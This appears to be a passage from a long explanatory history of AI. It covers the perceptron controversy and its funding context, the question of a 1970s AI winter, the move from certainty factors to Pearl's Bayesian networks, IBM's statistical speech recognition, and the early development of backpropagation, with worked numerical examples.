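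Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for the Navy's early support of Rosenblatt, mentioned another handicap. Rosenblatt had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, although the Navy worked with him anyway. Yovits also doubted that more money would have helped, because the components for a large machine did not yet exist. These officials were recalling why they did not pay for something that later succeeded, so they had a reason to play down what money could have done. But Yovits was right that later neural networks depended on much faster hardware.

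Symbolic AI was in a far better position. ARPA supplied about three quarters of all American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and most of it went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. ARPA also paid for computers, which were scarce. The SRI group did not get a digital computer for simulating its networks until June 1964, late in the project.

Research funding in general tightened from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget limited military funding to research with a direct military use. At a memorial for Rosenblatt in July 1971, O'Brien called him a victim of the amendment and said that grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". That is several times what Denicoff remembered the Navy offering, but the two figures may not cover the same work. O'Brien spoke of several agencies, and Rosenblatt had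 other projects, including experiments on whether memories could be transferred between rats.

The amendment and the book came at almost the same time, so it is hard to blame the book for any funding Rosenblatt lost after 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday, two years after the book appeared. Olazaran found very little about what Rosenblatt had thought of the book.

### Block's reply

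David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked on perceptrons with Rosenblatt, complained in a 1970 review of Minsky and Papert's book that they had chosen the wrong machine. He said they had treated the one-layer perceptron as the "final structure", when it was a "temporary handhold". He found its learning theorem encouraging because it showed that even the simplest adaptive network could improve. Researchers like Rosenblatt were more interested in networks with several layers, with feedback, and with connections between units in the same layer.

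Widrow made a similar complaint years later. He thought the book's mathematics was good, but that Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything".

Block also argued that parity and connectedness were strange tests for a model of human perception, since people are bad at both. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or an even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral-like patterns. Only one is connected, and it is almost impossible to see which. Block wrote that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception and would have disliked a machine that went beyond it.

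This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of what the eye takes in at a glance, but a weaker one of it as a model of the mind, because a person who traces the pattern with a finger or counts the dots will get the answer. People solve these problems one step at a time, as do the serial programs that the book contrasted with perceptrons. The defence also does not help an engineer, who may want a machine to do things that people find hard.

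Block was right about networks with more layers, and Minsky and Papert's hunch was wrong. But in 1970 he had little evidence for his optimism. He admitted that work on these networks "has been difficult" and could say only that their capabilities were mostly unexplored. A funding agency that had watched two groups fail to train such networks had little reason to prefer his guess to Minsky and Papert's.

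### How a book about one layer became a verdict on all neural networks

Olazaran wanted to explain why people took theorems about one-layer machines as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. He drew on a school of sociologists who study how scientific disputes end. They argue that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never settles a dispute. In their view, a dispute ends when one side no longer has the money, equipment and allies to defend its interpretation. Afterwards the winners' interpretation looks obvious, and people wrongly remember it as the reason the dispute ended.

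Olazaran argues that this happened to *Perceptrons*. By 1969 Widrow had moved to other problems, the SRI group had joined the symbolic camp and Rosenblatt was short of money. Symbolic AI had ARPA's support and the best computers, and its leaders had been dismissing neural networks for years. When Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman compiled the main early collection of AI papers in 1963, they left out neural networks because progress there was "barely discernible". Few people were left to insist that the theorems covered only one kind of machine. So the sweeping interpretation of the book resulted from the dispute's closure rather than causing it.

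In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) called this the "official interpretation" and traced it to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system for allocating money and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history. The theorems had not changed, so they alone cannot explain why people drew such different conclusions from them.

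Olazaran's timeline is convincing, but it does not fully support his theory. He holds that one side's technical superiority can never explain why it won, because the dispute itself decides which side is superior. He took this principle from other sociologists, not from his interviews. Both sides agreed that nobody could yet train more than one layer. They disagreed about whether the problem was temporary, and this was the question on which money and prestige could sway opinion.

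The book did do some damage. The mathematician Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were a waste of money and effort. Minsky told Bernstein that the book had been "too good", because it solved all the easy problems and left students nothing to do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture, Haigh noted that by the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks no longer mentioned connectionism. The book probably discouraged newcomers more than it drove out people already in the field.

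Even so, research on neural networks continued. Minsky also told Bernstein that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject, which may be true of perceptrons in the narrow sense but is false of neural networks. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States worked on networks that retrieve a whole memory from part of it. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections could organise themselves into maps. Grossberg developed networks that learn without a teacher, and Michael Arbib, Jack Cowan, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima also stayed in the field. Much of this work was closer to brain science or psychology than to AI, and a larger share of it was European than before.

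Widrow, Arbib, Cowan and Kohonen are among the seventeen researchers interviewed in *Talking Nets*, an oral history of the field. Its publisher says the interviewees "agree about some things and disagree about more", which is a good reason not to base the history on any one person's memory, including Minsky's.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh disputes that there was an AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Many accounts, including Wikipedia's, describe one, and they usually trace it to a report that the mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. They say Lighthill's criticism ended British support for AI and made American agencies more sceptical.

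Haigh points out that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Lighthill approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to spending money on a grand science of machine intelligence meant to unite the two. According to Olazaran, the report gave research resembling neural networks as much attention as symbolic AI. So this "winter" has little to do with the fate of the perceptron, although popular histories sometimes treat the two as one event.

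To find out whether the field shrank, Haigh looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

| Year | SIGART members |
|---|---|
| 1969 | about 620 |
| 1973 | 1,241 |
| 1978 | 3,500 |

Membership in the ACM's AI group nearly tripled in the five years that should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, usually called a golden age. In the lecture, he counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, a sign that universities were starting to teach AI as an ordinary part of computer science.

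These figures measure interest in AI, not funding, and a field can attract members while its grants shrink. SIGART's membership is also weak evidence about Britain, where Lighthill's report had its most direct effect. Haigh's evidence counts strongly against a decline in AI as a whole, but much less against the claim that some laboratories lost a lot of money.

Haigh accepts that some of them may have. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, and the agency, now called DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its grants. The change most affected a few elite laboratories that had depended on ARPA funding with few conditions. The cuts hit robotics especially hard, including work on SRI's robot, Shakey.

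Haigh adds that people from these laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad years were remembered as the whole field's. Something similar may have happened with *Perceptrons*. Minsky, Papert and Rosenblatt were the best-known people in the dispute, and histories that concentrate on them leave out Widrow's work on antennas, the Army's expiring grant and most of the work done in Europe and Japan.

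### Does AI again depend too much on one approach?

In *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, Steels, Dooms and van Trijp (2026) see a warning for the present in this history. They describe AI as an ecosystem in which ideas appear, combine, fade and sometimes become useful again decades later, and they argue that the dominant approaches are now crowding out the alternatives. In its announcement of the book, VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Steels is an emeritus professor, names generative AI as the main example. If researchers abandon the other traditions, nobody will be left to supply the ideas needed when the dominant approach gets stuck.

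*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that a group with varied ideas searches more widely and is less likely to settle on a wrong answer too soon. It gives an example from medicine. Early evidence persuaded most researchers that bacteria did not cause peptic ulcers, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped, although the hypothesis later proved correct. Neural networks, which most of the field regarded as a dead end in 1970, are another obvious example in support of the argument.

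The best reply is that a field has good reasons to concentrate on what works. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) warns that relying on one method is as fragile as planting one crop, but it also describes what a shared method can achieve. For example, deep-learning designs developed for language also helped predict protein structures. When many fields use the same tools, an improvement in one quickly reaches the others. Symbolic AI had no comparably broad success in 1970, so the case for concentrating on one approach is stronger now than it was then.

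The examples are also selective. People remember neural networks and the ulcer bacterium because they came back. Far more ideas were probably abandoned for good reason, but nobody keeps a list of them. It is also unclear whether more diverse funding would have made deep learning arrive much sooner. Widrow and the SRI group had money in the early 1960s and still could not train a second layer, and Denicoff doubted that large sums would have made the difference for Rosenblatt.

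This reply is a good argument against moving a large part of AI's budget to rival approaches, but a weaker one against continuing to fund a few of them, which costs little. A $50,000 Navy grant was a twentieth of a million-dollar ARPA grant, and small groups kept neural network research going through the 1970s without ARPA's millions.

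## How did probability return to AI, and what did Pearl contribute?

Symbolic AI, which received most of the funding by 1970, lacked a good way to deal with uncertain evidence. A cough makes pneumonia more likely without proving it, and much expert knowledge is of this kind. Probability theory was designed for such cases, and some of the earliest diagnostic programs used it. Most AI researchers gave it up in the early 1970s. They returned to it in the late 1980s, largely because of work by Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

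### Too many numbers

Suppose a program has to consider ten diseases and ten symptoms, each either present or absent. A patient may have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of diseases, each with any of 1,024 combinations of symptoms. A complete description of the probabilities takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one therefore follows from the others. Hospitals didn't have enough records to estimate all these numbers, and doctors couldn't guess them. Each additional symptom would roughly double the total.

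Early programs got around this by assuming that each patient has exactly one of the diseases and that, among patients with the same disease, the symptoms occur independently of each other (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991, *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*). A program covering ten diseases and ten symptoms then needs only 109 numbers: 100 for how often each disease produces each symptom, and 9 for how common the diseases are. Critics called this method "idiot's Bayes", but in 1974 a program by de Dombal and his colleagues that used it averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%.

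Enthusiasm faded anyway. Henrion and colleagues mention poor user interfaces, assumptions that seemed too crude for medicine, and the difficulty of explaining a calculation to doctors in terms they would trust. Many of the people building the new rule-based programs also knew little about probability, and came to believe that it required either an impractical number of probabilities or a grossly oversimplified model of the disease.

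### Certainty factors

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed meningitis and blood infections using rules that its developers got from specialists. It eventually had about 500. The specialists used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the developers needed a way to record how strongly each rule supported its conclusion. As they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they first intended to use probabilities, but Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised certainty factors instead. These are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. The specialist gives one number per rule and never has to estimate how common a disease is.

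In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman shows how certainty factors combine. In his example, Mr. Holmes gets a call from Dr. Watson, a neighbour fond of practical jokes, who claims to hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, confirms it. The conclusion that the alarm is sounding gets a factor of 0.5 from Watson's call and 0.9 from Gibbons's. Two positive factors a and b for the same conclusion combine to a + b − ab, which here is 0.95. The rule leading from the alarm to a burglary has a factor of 0.99. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.99 gives a factor of 0.94 for a burglary.

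The method had serious flaws. Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that it can rank diagnoses in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half the remaining doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.5. If it raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor is 0.75. The second disease gets the higher score, although it is less likely than the first.

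Certainty factors also count the same evidence more than once. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, when radio, television and newspapers all reported thousands of deaths. If each report has a factor of, say, 0.6, the three combine to 0.94, even if all the journalists relied on the same telephone interview.

MYCIN's developers knew about many of these problems. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo that described five alternatives and favoured one that would have required estimates of how common each disease was. The group never adopted it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Adams thought the program worked well despite its flaws because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. It was also meant to identify a group of leading candidates rather than the single best diagnosis, so errors in ranking them mattered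 less.

The choice of method mattered more in PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. Its developers tried several schemes, including certainty factors, before they tried probabilities. According to Henrion and colleagues, the expert who judged the results immediately noticed the improvement with probabilities, without knowing which scheme was in use. The probabilistic version still assumed that the findings were independent, as the programs of the early 1970s had.

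Certainty factors did not avoid that assumption. Heckerman proved that the formula a + b − ab follows from probability theory if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. When there are more than two possible diseases, this is a stronger assumption than the one behind "idiot's Bayes". MYCIN's developers had wanted to avoid unrealistic assumptions but adopted worse ones without noticing. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe later wrote with Heckerman, concludes that networks based on probability overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

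### The expert-systems boom and bust

Meanwhile, rule-based programs had become a business. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, their best advertisement was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. XCON turned customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed assembly plans. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the new expert-system companies, recalled that such companies were forming at "what seemed like one a week".

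Governments joined in. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, warned that America would lose its lead in computing without massive public investment. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

Some researchers foresaw the trouble. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles and the start-ups failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999.

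Haigh attributes the collapse of the market mainly to the cost of maintaining expert systems. Companies had bought them to save on scarce experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few other companies could afford it, especially since the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. The systems' origins in university laboratories don't fully explain their failure, because relational databases also went from university prototypes to start-ups in these years and became standard in business.

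This explanation of the bust does not involve the flaws in certainty factors. XCON configured computer orders rather than diagnosing illnesses, and DEC kept using it despite the expense. The bust is good evidence that hand-written rules are expensive to maintain, but weaker evidence about what a program with enough rules could do.

### Pearl's two books

Pearl trained as an electrical engineer and physicist and worked on superconductivity and computer memories before joining UCLA in 1970, according to Wang's *AI's Hall of Fame* (2011). His 1984 book, *Heuristics*, is about search, the problem of finding a good sequence of moves without trying them all. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which option looks most promising. In *Questions and Answers*, Nilsson singles out Pearl's method for discovering heuristics, which is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier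 version. For example, if you could lift any tile in a sliding-tile puzzle and put it where it belongs, you would need one move per misplaced tile. The number of misplaced tiles is therefore a useful estimate of how many moves the real puzzle takes.

The book also uses a good deal of probability. Pearl treated the errors of a heuristic as random and calculated how much searching a program would have to do on average. He was using probability to analyze the program, but the program itself did not reason with probabilities.

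By then Pearl was already working on programs that used probability. In the late 1970s he had read a paper in which David Rumelhart, later one of the developers of backpropagation, argued that readers combine evidence from the letters on the page with expectations from the context. Certainty factors could not easily combine inferences in both directions, but probability theory could. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, Pearl (1982) attacked the "myth" that a practical program for uncertain reasoning had to distort or ignore some of the laws of probability.

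Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, remembers that in 1985 Pearl asked him whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network". Purcell chose the longer name because it sounded more poetic. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) brought the theory and the methods of calculation together.

### How a Bayesian network saves numbers

A Bayesian network has one node for each variable and arrows between some of them, usually from causes to effects. The arrows may not form a cycle. The variables with arrows pointing directly to X are the parents of X. Each variable has a small table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

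P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The vertical bar means "given". A missing arrow is a claim about independence. In Holmes's case, no arrow runs from the burglary to Watson's call, because Watson reacts only to the alarm. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm is sounding, learning about a burglary doesn't change the chance that Watson will call.

With 20 yes/no variables and no assumptions about how they are related, a program needs 1,048,575 numbers, as in the medical example. If the variables form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before it (its parent), the first needs one number and each of the other 19 needs two, one for each value of its parent, for a total of 39. Most real networks fall between these extremes. If no variable has more than three parents, 20 variables need at most 160 numbers.

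A variable with many parents can still need a huge table. A symptom with ten possible causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers. It is often reasonable to assume that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance pᵢ of producing the symptom. The probability that at least one does is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one factor for each cause present, so ten numbers are enough.

The numbers are also easier to get. Doctors are usually more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how often people with the symptom have the disease, and the first figure is more stable. In the earlier example of coughing patients, a fever raised the chance of pneumonia from 5% to 17%. If an outbreak doubles the share with pneumonia to 10%, a fever raises the chance to 31%. A rule that infers pneumonia from fever would then need a new number, while the network would only need an updated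 figure for how common pneumonia is.

Heckerman lists several people who developed these diagrams independently, beginning with Sewall Wright in 1921, and decision analysts were using a more general version by 1981. Pearl worked out how the arrows encode independence and how a computer can use them to calculate efficiently.

### Explaining away

Suppose Holmes's alarm sounds whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake, and never otherwise. Each night the chance of a burglary is 0.01 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.02, and the two are independent. In 10,000 nights there will be about 100 burglaries and 200 earthquakes, with both on 2 nights. The alarm therefore sounds on 298 nights, and on 100 of these there is a burglary. Hearing the alarm raises the chance of a burglary from 0.01 to 100/298, or about 0.34.

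Holmes now hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. Of the 200 nights with an earthquake, 2 also have a burglary, so the chance of a burglary drops back to 0.01. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. Kim and Pearl (1983) used a version of this story in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* and wrote that the news "explains away" the alarm.

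Independent rules get this wrong. A program might have the rules "if there is an earthquake, the alarm sounds" and "if the alarm sounds, suspect a burglary". News of an earthquake then makes the alarm more likely, which makes a burglary more likely, when the news should make a burglary less likely. The second rule works well when Holmes learns about the alarm from his neighbours but fails when he infers it from an earthquake, because a rule of this kind applies in the same way however the program arrived at its premise.

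Adding a third rule, "if there is an earthquake, a burglary is less likely", does not solve the problem. If nobody has told Holmes that the alarm is sounding, an earthquake should leave the chance of a burglary at 0.01, but the new rule lowers it. To get every case right, the programmer would need a separate rule for each combination of observations, and the number of rules would grow as fast as the table of probabilities that rules were supposed to avoid.

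The Bayesian network needs only six probabilities: one for a burglary, one for an earthquake, and four for the alarm, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake happening or not. Explaining away follows from the calculation, so nobody has to add it separately.

### Passing messages

Adding up the probabilities of all possible states would take far too long in a large network. Pearl's 1982 paper gave a faster method for trees, which are networks where each variable has at most one parent. Each variable exchanges short messages with its neighbours, and each message summarises all the evidence on one side of a link.

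Holmes's case becomes a tree if we leave out the earthquake as a separate variable and let the alarm sound with probability 0.02 when there is no burglary. Both neighbours, Watson and Gibbons, have called. Heckerman gives the probability that Watson calls as 0.8 if the alarm is sounding and 0.4 if it isn't. For Gibbons, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.04.

1. Watson's node sends the alarm node the pair (0.8, 0.4), and Gibbons's node sends (0.4, 0.04).
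2. The alarm node multiplies them to get (0.32, 0.016). The two calls are 20 times as likely if the alarm is sounding.
3. The alarm node works out how likely the calls are with and without a burglary. With a burglary the alarm is certain, so the answer is 0.32. Without one it is 0.02 × 0.32 + 0.98 × 0.016, or about 0.022. It sends this pair to the burglary node.
4. The burglary node multiplies the pair by its own starting probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of a burglary is now about 0.13.

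Messages also go down the tree, from causes to effects, and these could cause evidence to be counted twice. If the burglary node sent its new value of 0.13 back to the alarm node, the alarm node would count the neighbours' calls a second time and put the chance that the alarm is sounding at 0.77, when the correct figure is 0.38. The two nodes could keep raising each other's values indefinitely. Pearl prevented this by removing from each message whatever the recipient had contributed to it. The burglary node therefore sends back 0.01, and the values settle after a single pass through the tree.

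Kim and Pearl extended the method to variables with several parents, as long as there is only one path between any two variables. This covers the full story, including the earthquake. The work grows only in proportion to the number of variables if each table stays small.

### Why exact answers are hard in general

Most real networks have more than one path between some variables. If Gibbons sometimes calls because Watson has phoned her, the alarm affects her call by two routes, and simple message passing can count the same evidence twice. Researchers soon found exact methods for such networks, but these can become very slow when a network has many loops.

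Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions on yes/no variables, such as "A is true or B is false". In the network, a fair coin decides each variable, each condition has its own node, and a final node is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that the final node is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for calculating probabilities in every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. In 1993 Dagum and Luby showed that even approximate answers are hard to compute in general, a result that *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*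 lists beside Cooper's.

Like Minsky and Papert's theorems, these results are about a whole class of cases, and many useful cases in the class can still be easy. Henrion and colleagues describe a network of about 1,000 variables, many with several possible values, for nerve and muscle disorders. A program called HUGIN could make exact diagnoses with it in under five seconds. Exact methods looked hopeless for another network, which covered internal medicine and had about 4,500 nodes and many loops. But a program that searched for the most probable combinations of diseases found them in seconds. Its success depended on good heuristics, the subject of Pearl's earlier book.

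Leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted the probabilistic approach "within just a few years", according to Stuart Russell, whose 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig gave probability a central place.

### Speech recognition at IBM

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been using probability successfully all along, mostly outside what people called AI. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its mainframe computers, and the group worked on turning speech into text. Most AI researchers assumed that a program would have to know a lot about language and the world to do this, because many words sound alike. Jelinek's group encoded very little such knowledge, and he joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group instead gave the program statistics from a huge amount of text.

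The program looked for the sequence of words W that best explained the recorded sound S, meaning the one with the largest value of

P(W) × P(S | W).

The first factor measures how likely people are to use the words in that order, and the second measures how well the words fit the sound. "Two dollars" and "too dollars" fit the sound equally well, but "two dollars" is far more common in writing, so the system chooses it.

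A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ different ten-word sequences, too many to estimate a probability for each from any collection of text. The group used a hidden Markov model, which in its simplest form assumes that each word depends only on the one before, so it needs probabilities for only 25 million pairs of words. The group got its text by luck, because IBM had put 100 million words of legal documents into machine-readable form while defending itself against an antitrust suit. By 1984, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs based on the same approach ran on home computers. Language models still assign probabilities to the next piece of text, but they take far more than one previous word into account.

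In Pearl's terms, a hidden Markov model is a simple Bayesian network, a chain of hidden variables that each produce one observation. But Pearl expected human experts to draw the network's arrows and often to supply the numbers, so that a program could justify its conclusions in terms people understood. IBM got its numbers by counting, and a linguist could not have interpreted most of them. Pearl has criticised later systems of this kind as mere curve fitting.

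Together, Pearl and Jelinek answered the two practical objections to probability, that it needed too many numbers and that nobody could supply them. The first objection relied on correct arithmetic, since a completely general description of 20 yes/no variables does need 1,048,575 numbers, but a useful program doesn't need a completely general description. Widrow's failure to train a second layer was a similar obstacle. It reflected the methods people had at the time, so it was a good reason to expect slow progress but a poor reason to think progress would never come.

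In 1974, de Dombal's program was already diagnosing abdominal pain better than experts, using a form of probability that most AI researchers considered too crude for medicine. The objections to probability could not account for that result, which should have made people less confident in them. Still, many practical obstacles never go away, and it is easier to recognize in hindsight the ones that do.

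## What does deep learning inherit from earlier AI, and what was new?

In the 1960s, Widrow's group and the builders of Minos tried and failed to train a second layer of weights. In the mid-1980s researchers showed that backpropagation could do it, and today's language models still depend on that method. These models also owe much to older work. Their artificial neurons resemble Rosenblatt's, and IBM's speech recognisers already used next-word probabilities.

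### A two-layer network for XOR

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network that computes XOR with a single hidden unit. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and directly to the output unit, all with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are 1. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

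| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

The hidden unit computes the product x₁x₂, so the output unit's sum is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A perceptron of order 2 computes XOR with the same formula. In a perceptron, though, someone must supply the detector for x₁x₂ in advance, or random wiring must produce it by chance.

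Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that threshold neurons connected without loops can compute any yes/no function of yes/no inputs (Liu, 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers still lacked a way to find the weights of such networks from examples.

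### Why threshold units blocked training

The perceptron's learning rule can't adjust a hidden unit, because the training examples don't give that unit's correct output. An obvious alternative is to change one of the unit's weights slightly and see whether the network's final error shrinks.

With threshold units, a small change to a weight almost never changes the error. If a hidden unit's sum is 1 and its threshold is 1.5, raising a weight from 1 to 1.1 leaves the unit off and the final error unchanged. Raising the weight far enough makes the unit's output jump from 0 to 1. The slope of the output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so a training program can't use it to find which small changes would reduce the error.

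Removing the threshold and letting each unit output its weighted sum would give a useful slope. But a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so a network with a hidden layer could then do no more than a single layer.

The solution is a unit whose output is smooth but not simply proportional to its input. In the version of their report that appeared as a book chapter, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) mostly used the logistic function

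y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the weighted sum plus a constant called the bias, which does the job of a threshold. The output rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, and its slope is y(1 − y). The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when the unit is halfway between off and on.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

A tiny network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1. The weight from the input to the hidden unit is 0 and the hidden unit has no bias, so its sum is 0 and its output is 0.5. The weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 2 and the output unit's bias is −1, so its sum is also 0 and its output y is 0.5. The correct output d is 1. If the error is defined as E = ½(y − d)², it is 0.125.

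Backpropagation works out how quickly the error would change if each quantity in the network rose slightly, starting at the output:

1. For the output itself, the rate is y − d = −0.5. It is negative because a higher output would reduce the error.
2. The output unit's slope is 0.25, so the rate for its sum is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125.
3. The hidden unit contributes to that sum through a weight of 2, so the rate for the hidden unit's output is −0.125 × 2 = −0.25.
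4. The hidden unit's slope is also 0.25, so the rate for its sum is −0.0625. Since the input is 1, this is also the rate for the weight between the input and the hidden unit.

That weight should therefore go up, and nobody had to specify the hidden unit's correct output to work this out. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 reduces the error from 0.125 to about 0.119, close to the reduction expected from the rate.

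A hidden unit usually affects several units in the next layer, so its share of the blame is a sum over all of them. If δₖ is the rate for the sum of unit k in the next layer, and wⱼₖ is the weight from hidden unit j to unit k, then

δⱼ = yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) × ∑ₖ wⱼₖδₖ.

The rate for a weight leading into unit j is δⱼ times the output of the unit at the other end. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly, in proportion to its rate and in the direction that reduces the error.

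Backpropagation is also efficient. Its backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass that produces the answer, so the two together take about as much as running the network twice. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. In a network with a million weights, backpropagation is therefore several hundred thousand times faster.

### The Nature paper and its forerunners

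Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented their method as a generalisation of the rule Widrow and Hoff devised to train a single adaline. They noted that David Parker had independently derived a similar method and that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar one. The web article *Backprop* also names Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos, who worked out the underlying calculation in the 1970s. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long computations and had no interest in neural networks.

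*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. The calculus behind the method was already known, and the paper was important mainly for showing what hidden units could learn.

In one experiment, the network learned to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its centre. It took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows and used two hidden units. Inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row gave each hidden unit a sum of zero. The weight sizes for the three pairs were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the differences in an asymmetrical row could not cancel out.

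Another network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it output the person or people who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about nationality, age or family. After training, one hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another recorded the generation and a third the branch of the family. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it answered the remaining four correctly.

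Four questions are a very small test. But the hidden units had learned representations, which the Mark I's association units could not do because their wiring was fixed. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that such units are not truly hidden, because they "do not learn representations".

The new method lacked the perceptron's guarantee of success. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though much better weights exist. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely caused serious trouble, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections opened up ways around these minima. They had experiments in which the method worked, but no convergence theorem of the kind Minsky and Papert thought someone might find.

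### The 1988 objection

Minsky and Papert added a new chapter to *Perceptrons* for its 1988 edition. Papert summarised the chapter's argument in his Daily Papert essay comparing the history of AI to a fairy tale. He wrote that recent theories of neural networks might rest on "quicksand", because all the evidence came from toy-sized problems and no analysis showed that the methods would still work on problems of realistic size.

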